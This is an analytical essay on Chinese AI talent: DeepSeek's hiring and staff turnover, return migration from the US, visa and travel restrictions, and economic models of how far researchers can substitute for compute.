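Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to America, 900 stay, and ten of the 100 who return join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's staff would find that all ten had returned, although 90% of the 1,000 had stayed in America.

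By this reasoning, the figure for DeepSeek should be close to 100%. Some of the other 30% may have left the company and moved abroad, but the records for many of them are probably outdated or describe someone else's career.

In the update, people who had spent longer in the United States were no less likely to return. But only 13 had spent five years or more there, and the sample excludes people who settled in America for good and never joined DeepSeek.

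### How DeepSeek hires and organises people

DeepSeek's account of its hiring is consistent with a team trained in China. In a 2024 interview, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. They were mostly new graduates of leading universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years out of university. He conceded that the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but hoped DeepSeek could develop such people itself. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025) also describes a fairly young team that included current students.

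Liang's statement is hard to reconcile with the first study, since the whole core team worked on V2 and half of those with known careers had supposedly been abroad. He may have ignored short visits, or some of the foreign careers attributed to team members may be other people's. Both explanations are probably partly true.

DeepSeek gives its young researchers a lot of freedom. Liang told staff that assigned work should take no more than half their time, and that the company has no performance targets and generally no overtime (Royle, 2026, *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*). The research side has roughly two levels, Liang and the researchers (冯, 2026, *DeepSeek无人创业*). In the 2024 interview, Liang traced the company's compressed attention memory to one young researcher's idea, which a team then spent months getting to work.

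These habits may help DeepSeek use its chips well. Liang believes that people can do only six to eight hours of high-quality work a day, and that tired researchers make bad decisions that waste compute. If a laboratory can run only 50 experiments a month and chooses ten badly, it wastes a fifth of its research. But Liang has an interest in making DeepSeek sound like a good place to work, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the relaxed culture contributes to its results.

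DeepSeek has begun to hire more widely as it grows. In May 2026 it recruited Cui Tianyi, who had worked at the trading firm Jane Street, for a team that builds harnesses, the software that turns a model into an agent able to carry out tasks (Chow 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*). A month later it said it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). In September it advertised about 150 jobs for engineers with two to ten years of experience and none for researchers, whereas its recruitment in June had been broader (Tao 2026, *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications*).

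New people already make up a large part of the team. V4's author list includes 50 researchers and engineers whose first names begin with A to H. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), published that September, lists 83 in the same range, and nearly half of them are new. Zegart and Johnston's figures therefore describe the people who made DeepSeek famous more accurately than those who will build its next models.

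### Departures to rivals

Several prominent researchers have left DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* marks Luo as departed, and in November 2025 she became head of Xiaomi's MiMo laboratory. Bingxuan Wang joined Tencent at the end of that year, and Chong Ruan became chief scientist of the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai in January 2026. In April Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, joined ByteDance to help lead its work on agents.

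These losses contributed to DeepSeek's decision to seek outside investment. An article on *DeepSeek-V4* in ChinaTalk reports that the company did so in April 2026, partly to keep and recruit top staff and partly to pay for training larger models. According to 冯, Liang told investors that he would not compromise on keeping the team stable.

But most of the core team stayed. Of the original 31, 27 were still at DeepSeek when it published V4, while Luo and three others had left. DeepSeek marked only ten of the about 270 researchers and engineers on V4's list as departed. That list omits people who left before work on V4 began, so it understates total turnover.

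Few departures have become public since DeepSeek's first funding round. The company now gives staff stock options, and the largest go to important and long-serving employees. The options could make many of them rich, because investors value DeepSeek at more than 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) and it has only a few hundred employees. The newer author list is consistent with a stable team. Of the 45 people with first names from A to H who were still at DeepSeek when it published V4, at least 42 were there in September.

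When a researcher leaves DeepSeek for ByteDance or Tencent, their skills stay in China. DeepSeek may lose months of progress on one project, but such moves can spread unpublished knowledge among Chinese companies without a merger like the one in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Whether DeepSeek is typical

Zegart and Johnston's studies cover only DeepSeek, so they can't show whether its reliance on home-trained staff is typical. DeepSeek's leadership is less international than that of some rivals. Moonshot's founder earned his doctorate in America, and Tencent's chief AI scientist used to work at OpenAI. But leaders may have very different careers from their staff.

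In one year, nearly 70 technical employees left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its main models, and almost 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is far more people than DeepSeek is known to have lost. But a recruiter told the Chinese technology outlet Tech Planet, whose article also appeared on 凤凰网, that ByteDance's losses stand out because its AI workforce is so large. It is impossible to say whether Seed's staff were more likely to leave than DeepSeek's without knowing the size of the team.

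DeepSeek is more unusual in how few of its former employees start companies. Most joined other companies or went back to universities, and 冯 found almost no founders among them. By contrast, Lin Junyang has left Alibaba's Qwen team to start an AI company, and senior people from Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot have founded businesses. DeepSeek's flat structure may partly explain the difference, since few of its employees hold the management titles that attract investors.

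China produces many other graduates like those DeepSeek hired, but it may be harder to give them the same chips and funding. Before the United States restricted chip sales to China, Liang's hedge fund had become one of the few Chinese companies with more than 10,000 high-end chips, and until 2026 it paid for DeepSeek's research without outside investors. An equally talented graduate at a Chinese company without those chips would have had far less chance to test ideas.

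## Who returns to China, who stays, and why

Chinese researchers who return from American laboratories bring experience that papers can't fully convey. If thousands of them returned at once, China might catch up much faster, but there is no sign of that so far. Most of China's growth in AI talent seems to come from younger people who never left. But a few returnees now lead important companies and research teams.

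### The follow-up of 100 researchers

The best evidence on return migration is a December 2025 follow-up by Sheehan and Zhuang. It traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were then at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

In the past, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so 87 of the 100 is close to what one would expect. But with a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%, so the usual rate of departure could have doubled without the study detecting it. The study does show there was no exodus, even though the six years included the pandemic, prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists and new limits on Chinese students.

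That is somewhat surprising, because studies of many other disciplines found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin researchers leaving the United States. The AI job market may explain the difference, since a chemist who loses a grant or feels unwelcome on campus has fewer well-paid alternatives nearby than an AI researcher does. Nearly half of those who stayed work for American companies, mostly at seven giants including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Many moved there from universities during the six years.

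The 100 researchers were also unusually likely to stay. They had all reached the United States and published at a leading conference by 2019, and 40 of them are now professors at American universities. A new visa rule may hardly affect an established professor, but it can determine whether a 22-year-old in Beijing applies to Stanford. The follow-up was also too early to show how people would respond to the 2025 policy changes. If it located researchers by their employer's headquarters, as MacroPolo did, it would also miss those who moved to American companies' laboratories in China.

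### Graduates who never leave

Return migration on this scale explains little of the rise in China's retention rate. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin authors were at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. If the 100 researchers in America were 56% of the total, there were about 179 Chinese-origin authors, including about 66 at Chinese institutions. Adding the ten who returned makes 76, or about 42%. Even if everyone in a third country had also moved to China, the share would have been only about 50%.

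The retention rate for 2025 was 69%. Most of the increase must therefore come from people who weren't in the 2019 sample, many of whom were still students at the time. This inference relies on two samples of different sizes, but the gap between 42% and 69% is too large to be due to chance.

Some of the newer researchers may have studied abroad and returned to China before having a paper at the conference. They would raise the retention rate without appearing in the follow-up. But the careers of DeepSeek's authors also suggest that many researchers stay in China from the start.

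An analyst could answer much of the question with the records behind the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 count, which trace each researcher from first degree to current employer. For each graduation year, the analyst could count how many people took a doctorate in China, how many took one abroad and returned, and how many took one abroad and stayed. If graduates who never leave account for China's gain, the first group should have grown fastest. Repeating the follow-up with authors from 2022 would also help, since more of them would have started their doctorates after the pandemic and the restrictions of 2020.

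By a rough calculation, the current rate of return is far from a wave. If the Carnegie Endowment's percentages hold for all NeurIPS authors in 2025, about 3,000 Chinese-origin authors work in the United States. If 10% of them return over six years, about 50 go back each year, or 0.5% of the roughly 10,400 authors already in China. A tenfold increase would bring 500 a year, or about 5% of China's total. The United States would also lose a sixth of its Chinese-origin authors in the first year, so people would soon notice.

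### A few influential returnees

Returnees can still matter far more than their number suggests. Of the ten in the follow-up, two founded start-ups, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities. Three of the 87 who stayed at American institutions had founded companies in the United States, or one in 29, compared with one in five among the returnees, although the numbers are tiny. The difference probably arises because people who want to run something see a better chance of doing so in China, rather than because going home turns people into founders.

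Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, fits this explanation. He finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, then went to Carnegie Mellon University, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. He completed his doctorate in four years, about two fewer than usual, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken a research post at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang thought he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try to start a company.

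Accounts of when he returned differ. The Straits Times says he went back after his doctorate in 2019, while Sheehan and Zhuang put his return in 2023, when he founded Moonshot. If he left in 2019, he left before the American restrictions of 2020 and couldn't have brought home any inside knowledge of how American companies built the chatbots that followed. His value to China would then have come from his own ability and from what he had learned as a student, much of which he had already published.

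Moonshot now makes the best open-weight models, so Yang's decision probably helped keep the gap small, though it is harder to say by how much. DeepSeek, whose founder earned his degrees in China, has also come within months of the best American models. Without Yang, China would probably still have had a strong leading laboratory, though a slightly weaker one.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, is a different case because he came from OpenAI and could bring unpublished knowledge with him. But very few people have made such a move, and Tencent has filled many of the posts below him from within China. ChinaTechNews reports that Feng Jiashi, who now heads Tencent's team for multimodal models (which handle images and other media as well as text), came from ByteDance.

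Several university researchers have returned as well. The computer scientist Ling Haibin, who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie, a computer-vision researcher who once developed video technology at Microsoft, also returned from North America. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes both. They can train many students, but nothing suggests that either will soon affect the race to build the best language models.

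The newspaper chose its ten because their stories appealed to readers, and most work outside AI, in fields such as neurobiology and astronomy. It also says that dozens of scientists and experts made similar moves in the first half of 2026. Such a list can't show whether return migration is rising without figures for earlier years and for departures from China.

### American visas and prosecutions

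American policy towards Chinese researchers became harsher in 2018. That November the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Many of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links to Chinese institutions, and several collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022, although it still prosecutes individual cases, such as the one against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

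A presidential proclamation from May 2020, still in force, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the US if they have had ties to institutions that the US government believes help China's military acquire civilian technology. Undergraduates are exempt, so the rule affects people at the stage when most future AI researchers used to move to the US.

Uncertainty about these policies may have deterred more people than the rules themselves. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing visas, which left Chinese students unsure whether they could finish their degrees or stay to work. Several researchers told them that US customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of friends and colleagues. The pandemic also made the journey harder. In late 2025, the number of daily flights between the two countries was still less than 30% of what it had been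 before the pandemic.

Student visa policy has since become less predictable. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in critical fields. In August, President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. A doctorate takes about five years, so applicants also have to guess the next president's policy.

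Some evidence suggests that American policy had an effect, but it doesn't separate that effect from other causes. According to Stan, Carnegie China attributes the rise in retention both to tighter US visa rules, especially for graduate students in science, and to job openings in China's AI industry. The timing doesn't separate the two causes. Retention rose by at least 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when China's industry was growing, the pandemic had closed borders and the first restrictions had taken effect. It rose by another 12 points by 2025. The most recent measures came too late to explain much of either increase.

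A better test would compare graduates of universities that the 2020 proclamation targets with graduates of similar Chinese universities that it doesn't. Both groups have access to the same jobs at home. If the share staying in China rose much faster in the first group, American policy would be the likely reason.

### The H-1B fee

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign employees. The United States issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas by proclamation, and the fee has been in dispute since.

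Twenty states challenged the fee, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for them in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). In August the administration proposed a regulation that would charge companies $103,265 for each worker they sponsor (Bramwell, *Trump Devises New $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee After Court Defeat*, 2026; Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). The public had until 24 September to comment (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). That same month the administration also renewed the original fee, despite the court rulings (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

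A large AI company could easily afford the fee for a researcher it wants. An H-1B visa initially lasts up to three years, so the $103,265 fee comes to about $34,400 a year. That adds about 3% to the cost of a researcher who earns $1 million, but 23% for an engineer who earns $150,000. The fee would therefore do more to discourage start-ups and keep out unproven young people than to stop Google or OpenAI from hiring a top researcher.

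Nobody has yet shown that the fee has changed where AI researchers work. The latest talent count can't show this because it is based on NeurIPS 2025 papers, which were submitted months before the fee existed. Any effect of the fee itself would also be hard to separate from the effect of uncertainty about it. A company that doesn't know which version of the fee will apply next year may hire someone else, even if a court later strikes the fee down.

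### Pay, shares and research posts in China

China has become a more attractive place to do AI research. Five or ten years ago, it offered few opportunities to work at the forefront of the field. Now a Chinese researcher can help train a leading model without moving abroad or working in a second language.

Pay in China has also risen, with annual packages for the most sought-after specialists reaching 20 million yuan, or about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews. The moves behind this figure were mostly between employers in China or into new businesses, so Chinese companies are largely bidding against each other. Still, higher pay gives Chinese researchers in California more reason to consider going home and new graduates in Beijing more reason to stay. Chinese AI and chip companies are also giving engineers shares to keep them, Stan reports, as DeepSeek does with its stock options.

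However, China has a limited number of jobs in frontier AI research. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can afford to keep spending heavily on pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. If thousands of researchers returned from America, many would have to apply existing models or work at universities, where they would have far fewer chips.

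Chinese universities can offer early independence. The chip scientist Jiang Jianfeng, who moved from MIT to Peking University, was supervising doctoral students 18 months after finishing his own doctorate. The South China Morning Post says most academics take eight to ten years. It also reports that people who left the United States and Britain complained of insufficient funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects. These accounts come from people who moved, so they don't show how many others had the same complaints but stayed.

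China has also tried to attract foreigners, introducing a visa for scientists and offering large research grants over the past two years, according to The Straits Times. The K visa is for young people in science and technology and doesn't require a job offer from a Chinese employer. It began in October 2025, too recently to judge its effect. So far, at most about 5% of the leading researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere. One prominent recruit is the chemist Omar Yaghi, a Nobel laureate who joined Tsinghua in 2026 to lead a research centre that uses AI, though he isn't an AI researcher.

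### Chinese limits on foreign travel

China has begun to make it harder for some AI researchers to leave. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, based on anonymous sources, that leading specialists at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long applied such limits to senior officials, managers of state companies and some scientists in sensitive fields, but not generally to employees of private technology companies.

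In September, the restrictions spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who now need permission even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The rule isn't a complete travel ban, and it is unclear whether it covers the families of everyone under restriction. Bloomberg's sources said the government plans to add more people over time.

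Separate published rules that took effect on 15 September allow the government to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken technology import or export rules in a way that endangers the country's industrial or technological security. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that citizens who commit crimes abroad that harm national security can also be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. China's internet regulator said the measures wouldn't affect ordinary people with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). That may be true of most travellers, but ordinary research is not always easy to distinguish from an illegal transfer of technology.

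Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. China blocked the deal in April 2026. The earlier focus on state employees was also outdated, since many of China's best AI specialists built their careers in private companies after ChatGPT appeared, as InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports.

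The restrictions could raise retention among senior people, because they can't easily leave, but lower it among younger ones. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious researchers might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Someone who expects to become important enough to need a travel permit has a reason to leave before that happens.

The travel restrictions could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home. A researcher at Google who is considering a job at Alibaba now has to ask whether their family would still be able to travel freely. There is no data yet on how many people the restrictions have deterred, because those on private companies only became public in 2026. But China's best chance of a quick gain in talent is to persuade researchers in America to return, and the restrictions make returning riskier for them.

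## How far researchers can replace computing power

A laboratory with a fifth of its rival's compute for experiments can run only a fifth as many tests of the same size. To keep up, it needs either ideas that work five times as often or tests that use a fifth of the compute.

Good researchers can save computing power by running smaller experiments and by wasting less, for example by catching bugs before a run starts and stopping a failing run early. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion paper to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) considered a laboratory whose AI coders were far faster and more numerous than its human staff. They guessed that smaller experiments would speed up its research by 1.2–2 times and less waste by another 1.2–2 times, or at most four times together. A larger human staff would presumably gain less.

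Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, may matter more. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company staffed by its best researchers with one staffed by its median researchers. They typically answered that the first would progress 6.25 times as fast, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choices of experiments. The sample was tiny and consisted of the authors' friends. If the answers are roughly right, a few exceptional people could offset much of a chip shortage. By the last good count, however, the United States had more of the very best researchers than China.

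### A worked example

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that here relates researchers and experiment compute to the pace at which a laboratory improves its methods. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute, just as extra drivers are useless without extra buses. If it is between zero and one, the scarcer input limits how fast the laboratory can improve, however much of the other it adds, while above one, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute.

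The standard formula, with equal weights for the two inputs, is:

output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × researchers^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

Set American compute, researchers and output to 1, and give China a fifth of the compute. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes a simple square root:

- with as many researchers as the United States: √(0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.45
- with three times as many: √(0.2 × 3) ≈ 0.77

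At an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes a different kind of average, which the smaller number dominates:

- with as many researchers: 2 ÷ (1/0.2 + 1/1) ≈ 0.33
- with three times as many: 2 ÷ (1/0.2 + 1/3) = 0.375

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 1, tripling the number of researchers raises China's pace by 73%, and having five times as many would let China match the American pace. If the elasticity is 0.5, tripling the number raises China's pace by only 12.5%, and even an unlimited number would bring it to only 40% of the American pace.

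These paces can be converted into months using the growth rates assumed earlier, where methods become three times as efficient and effective compute grows tenfold each year. If China could copy nothing, it would fall about 1.3 months further behind each year at a pace of 0.77, and about 3.6 months at a pace of 0.375.

A threefold advantage is also generous to China. China has about 3.6 times as many active AI researchers as the United States, but only 1.2 times as many authors at NeurIPS. With 1.2 times the researchers, its pace would be 0.49 times the US pace at an elasticity of 1 and 0.34 times at an elasticity of 0.5. Even if researchers and compute were perfect substitutes, its pace would be the average of 0.2 and 1.2, or 0.7. With equal weights, a 20% lead in researchers can't make up for a fivefold shortage of chips at any elasticity.

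### What "1,000 times the talent" implies

The AI Futures Project's figures suggest that a Chinese talent advantage of 2–4 times would be useful, though the project dismissed it because 1,000 times the talent makes progress only 25 times faster in its model. If speed follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.47 (1,000^0.47 ≈ 25), so twice the talent gives 1.4 times the speed and four times the talent gives 1.9 times.

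The effect of the chip shortage can be estimated by assuming constant returns, which means that doubling both researchers and compute doubles the pace of progress. The exponent for compute is then 0.53, so a fivefold shortage slows progress by a factor of about 2.4. China's research talent would only partly offset this, and its methods would improve at about 60–80% of the American pace.

The result changes if China pools its chips, as it does in *AI 2027*, and the leading American developer has only 1.5–2 times as much compute. That gap would slow China's progress by a factor of 1.2–1.5. With 2–4 times the talent, China's methods would improve between 5% slower and about 50% faster than America's. They would still improve more slowly with only 1.2 times the talent.

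This calculation covers only methods, not the size of training runs. The American project would still have 1.5–2 times as much compute for training, so China's better methods would first have to make up that difference.

The figure of 25 is uncertain because Kokotajlo and Lifland built it from several guesses. They guessed that researchers working 30 times as fast would speed progress up sevenfold, that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by three, and that raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by another 2.5. They then reduced the total because AI copies would share the same blind spots. The factor of three is the most relevant to China, which would have more researchers rather than faster ones. It implies that 2–4 times as many researchers would make progress only about 1.25–1.6 times as fast.

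For compute, they guessed that a laboratory with a tenth of its chips would work at 40% of its former speed, which implies that a fivefold shortage slows it about 1.9 times. They based this on two informal polls, one of 185 people on Twitter and one of six AI safety researchers. They lowered the six researchers' median answer of 60% because frontier research needs more compute. If these figures replace the power law, the fivefold shortage still outweighs the talent, but the pooled shortage may not.

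Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried adding up the separate benefits of AI researchers, which gave a 417-fold speed-up, but they rejected that figure as too high. If they had used it, the exponent for talent would have been 0.87, and even twice the talent would have more than made up for having one-fifth as many chips.

A power law also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a lower elasticity, the first additions to a team help more, but speed approaches a limit as the team grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, a formula weighted to give 25 times the speed for 1,000 times the talent gives 3.6 times the speed for four times the talent. But with that formula, a laboratory with a tenth of its chips would keep 74% of its speed, far more than the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. The power law fits their two guesses together better.

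### Estimates from laboratories' records

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by using much more of it per employee.

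A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, China's researchers could make up for a severe shortage of chips.

But the companies may have needed the extra compute because their models were growing. An experiment on a model nearly as large as the best one took far more compute in 2024 than in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments each company could run with its compute, instead of using the raw amount of compute, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

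The estimate near zero has a serious weakness. Yearly figures for research compute weren't available, so the estimate assumes that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes research compute rise in step with model size whatever the companies really did, which pushes the estimate towards zero. The higher estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49 for the years since 2020, with a margin of error that includes 1, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently.

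Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research. Epoch points instead to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital. Factory machines and AI chips have little in common, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows that a value below one would not be unusual.

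The table applies these values to the equal-weights example. Each result is the pace at which China improves its methods with a fifth of the compute, relative to an American pace of 1.

| Elasticity | Basis | Same number of researchers | 1.2 times as many | Three times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments (rounded) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.375 |
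| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with other prices | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 1 | Illustration | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.29 |

China overtakes the American pace only in the bottom right-hand corner, with both a large advantage in researchers and a high elasticity.

### How laboratories divide their spending

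Budgets show how much compute goes into experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's 2024 spending with figures that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
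| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $190 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $110 million |

"Everything else" includes running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that were never released. OpenAI spent about 24 times as much on it as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Both ratios are far larger than the national gap in chips because Z.ai and MiniMax are fairly small, and China's compute is spread across many companies. Z.ai's figure also slightly understates its resources because it leaves out the servers the company owns.

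If followers could skip most experiments by copying, they should spend a larger share of their computing budget on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but much of the difference comes from one video model whose training cost is uncertain. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Both followers apparently still have to do a lot of their own experimenting. Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

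Denain and Wu's figures also show how little anyone knew about research compute when Whitfill and Wu made their estimates. Whitfill and Wu took their ratio of one to three from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its R&D compute as on final runs that year. The figures differ partly because they count different things as training, but the difference is very large for the most important number in the calculation.

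How companies divide their budgets is also evidence of the weights in the production function. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company that spends its money well will shift it between chips and researchers until another dollar on either brings the same progress. An input's share of spending then equals the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more of that input. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

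If researchers have a weight of one-third and compute two-thirds, talent helps China less than in the equal-weights example. At an elasticity of 1, tripling the researchers raises China's pace from 0.34 to 0.49. With equal weights, it rose from 0.45 to 0.77. But spending shares only show the effect of a small change under current conditions, not how quickly the benefit of adding researchers declines, which the elasticity measures.

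### Where better methods come from

The history of algorithmic progress is another kind of evidence. If better methods came from many small inventions that researchers could test with little compute, a country with more researchers should find more of them. Compute would matter more if better methods came from a few inventions that help mainly in very large training runs.

According to a widely used estimate from 2024, language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as a better procedure for adjusting the parameters or a different way of marking the order of words. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

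Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach modest accuracy, but 29 times as much for higher accuracy. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to training runs as large as those of 2023 and estimated that the transformer made those runs 352 times as efficient. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data made them another 3.7 times as efficient.

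The estimated total gain is 3,360-fold. These two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Much of the progress that looked like a steady flow of inventions may therefore have come from using two of them in ever larger training runs.

How many months a chip shortage sets a laboratory back depends on whether methods can improve without larger training runs. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. In the extreme case where methods improved only because runs got larger, a laboratory with a fifth of the compute would be about 14 months behind. If effective compute, which accounts for both training compute and better methods, grew tenfold a year, the delay would be eight months. Epoch AI, in a 2026 review of the research, guesses that better methods and data cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year,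 with a plausible range of 2 to 50 times. If that gain comes on top of the growth in training compute, the delay is only about five months.

Good ideas are also hard to recognise from small experiments. A method that would greatly improve a large model may look ordinary in a small one. The reverse also happens. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A laboratory short of chips can therefore invent many methods and still have trouble telling which ones deserve a large run. Better judgement helps, but even excellent researchers often guess wrong about which methods will work at large scale.

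However, Gundlach and colleagues had little compute. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Their estimates for 2023 extrapolate the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the trend would greatly change their figure of 352. Their analysis also ends in 2023, before laboratories began training models to reason at length.

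By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests to measure algorithmic progress, assumes that better methods bring the same gain at every scale. Properly testing this assumption would require leading models trained with very different amounts of compute, and the paper leaves that to later work.

Epoch AI thinks better data may account for most of the recent gains, because laboratories now filter their training text carefully, generate much of it with other models and pay outside firms large sums for more. This work needs many skilled people and may need fewer large experiments than designing a new model does. If so, researchers can replace compute more easily than the history of the transformer suggests, and China's large supply of engineers would be a greater advantage.

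### How few chips an invention needs

The best evidence that a shortage of chips might not matter much comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 methods used to train Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then looked up how much compute the inventors of each had used. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100 chips or fewer. A quarter needed almost no calculation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Google's researchers developed the transformer on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100.

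Barnett concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for it. But the hardware used to develop a typical invention has roughly doubled in power each year, and at that rate it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. That is still a small number for a leading Chinese laboratory. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, enough for 50 such projects at once if they used the chips for nothing else.

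Barnett counted only the experiments that appeared in the original papers. He left out failed ideas, unpublished trials and most of the later tests of whether a method still helped in a much larger model. He also couldn't include the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. His figures are therefore a better guide to the compute needed to come up with a good idea than to the compute needed to find out which ideas are good. However, the inventors had little reason to save compute, and researchers with fewer chips might have managed with less.

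The transformer fits both Barnett's findings and those of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers needed only eight chips to invent it, but most of its value appeared in training runs thousands of times larger. This suggests that China's chip shortage limits its laboratories' ability to choose among methods more than its researchers' ability to invent them.

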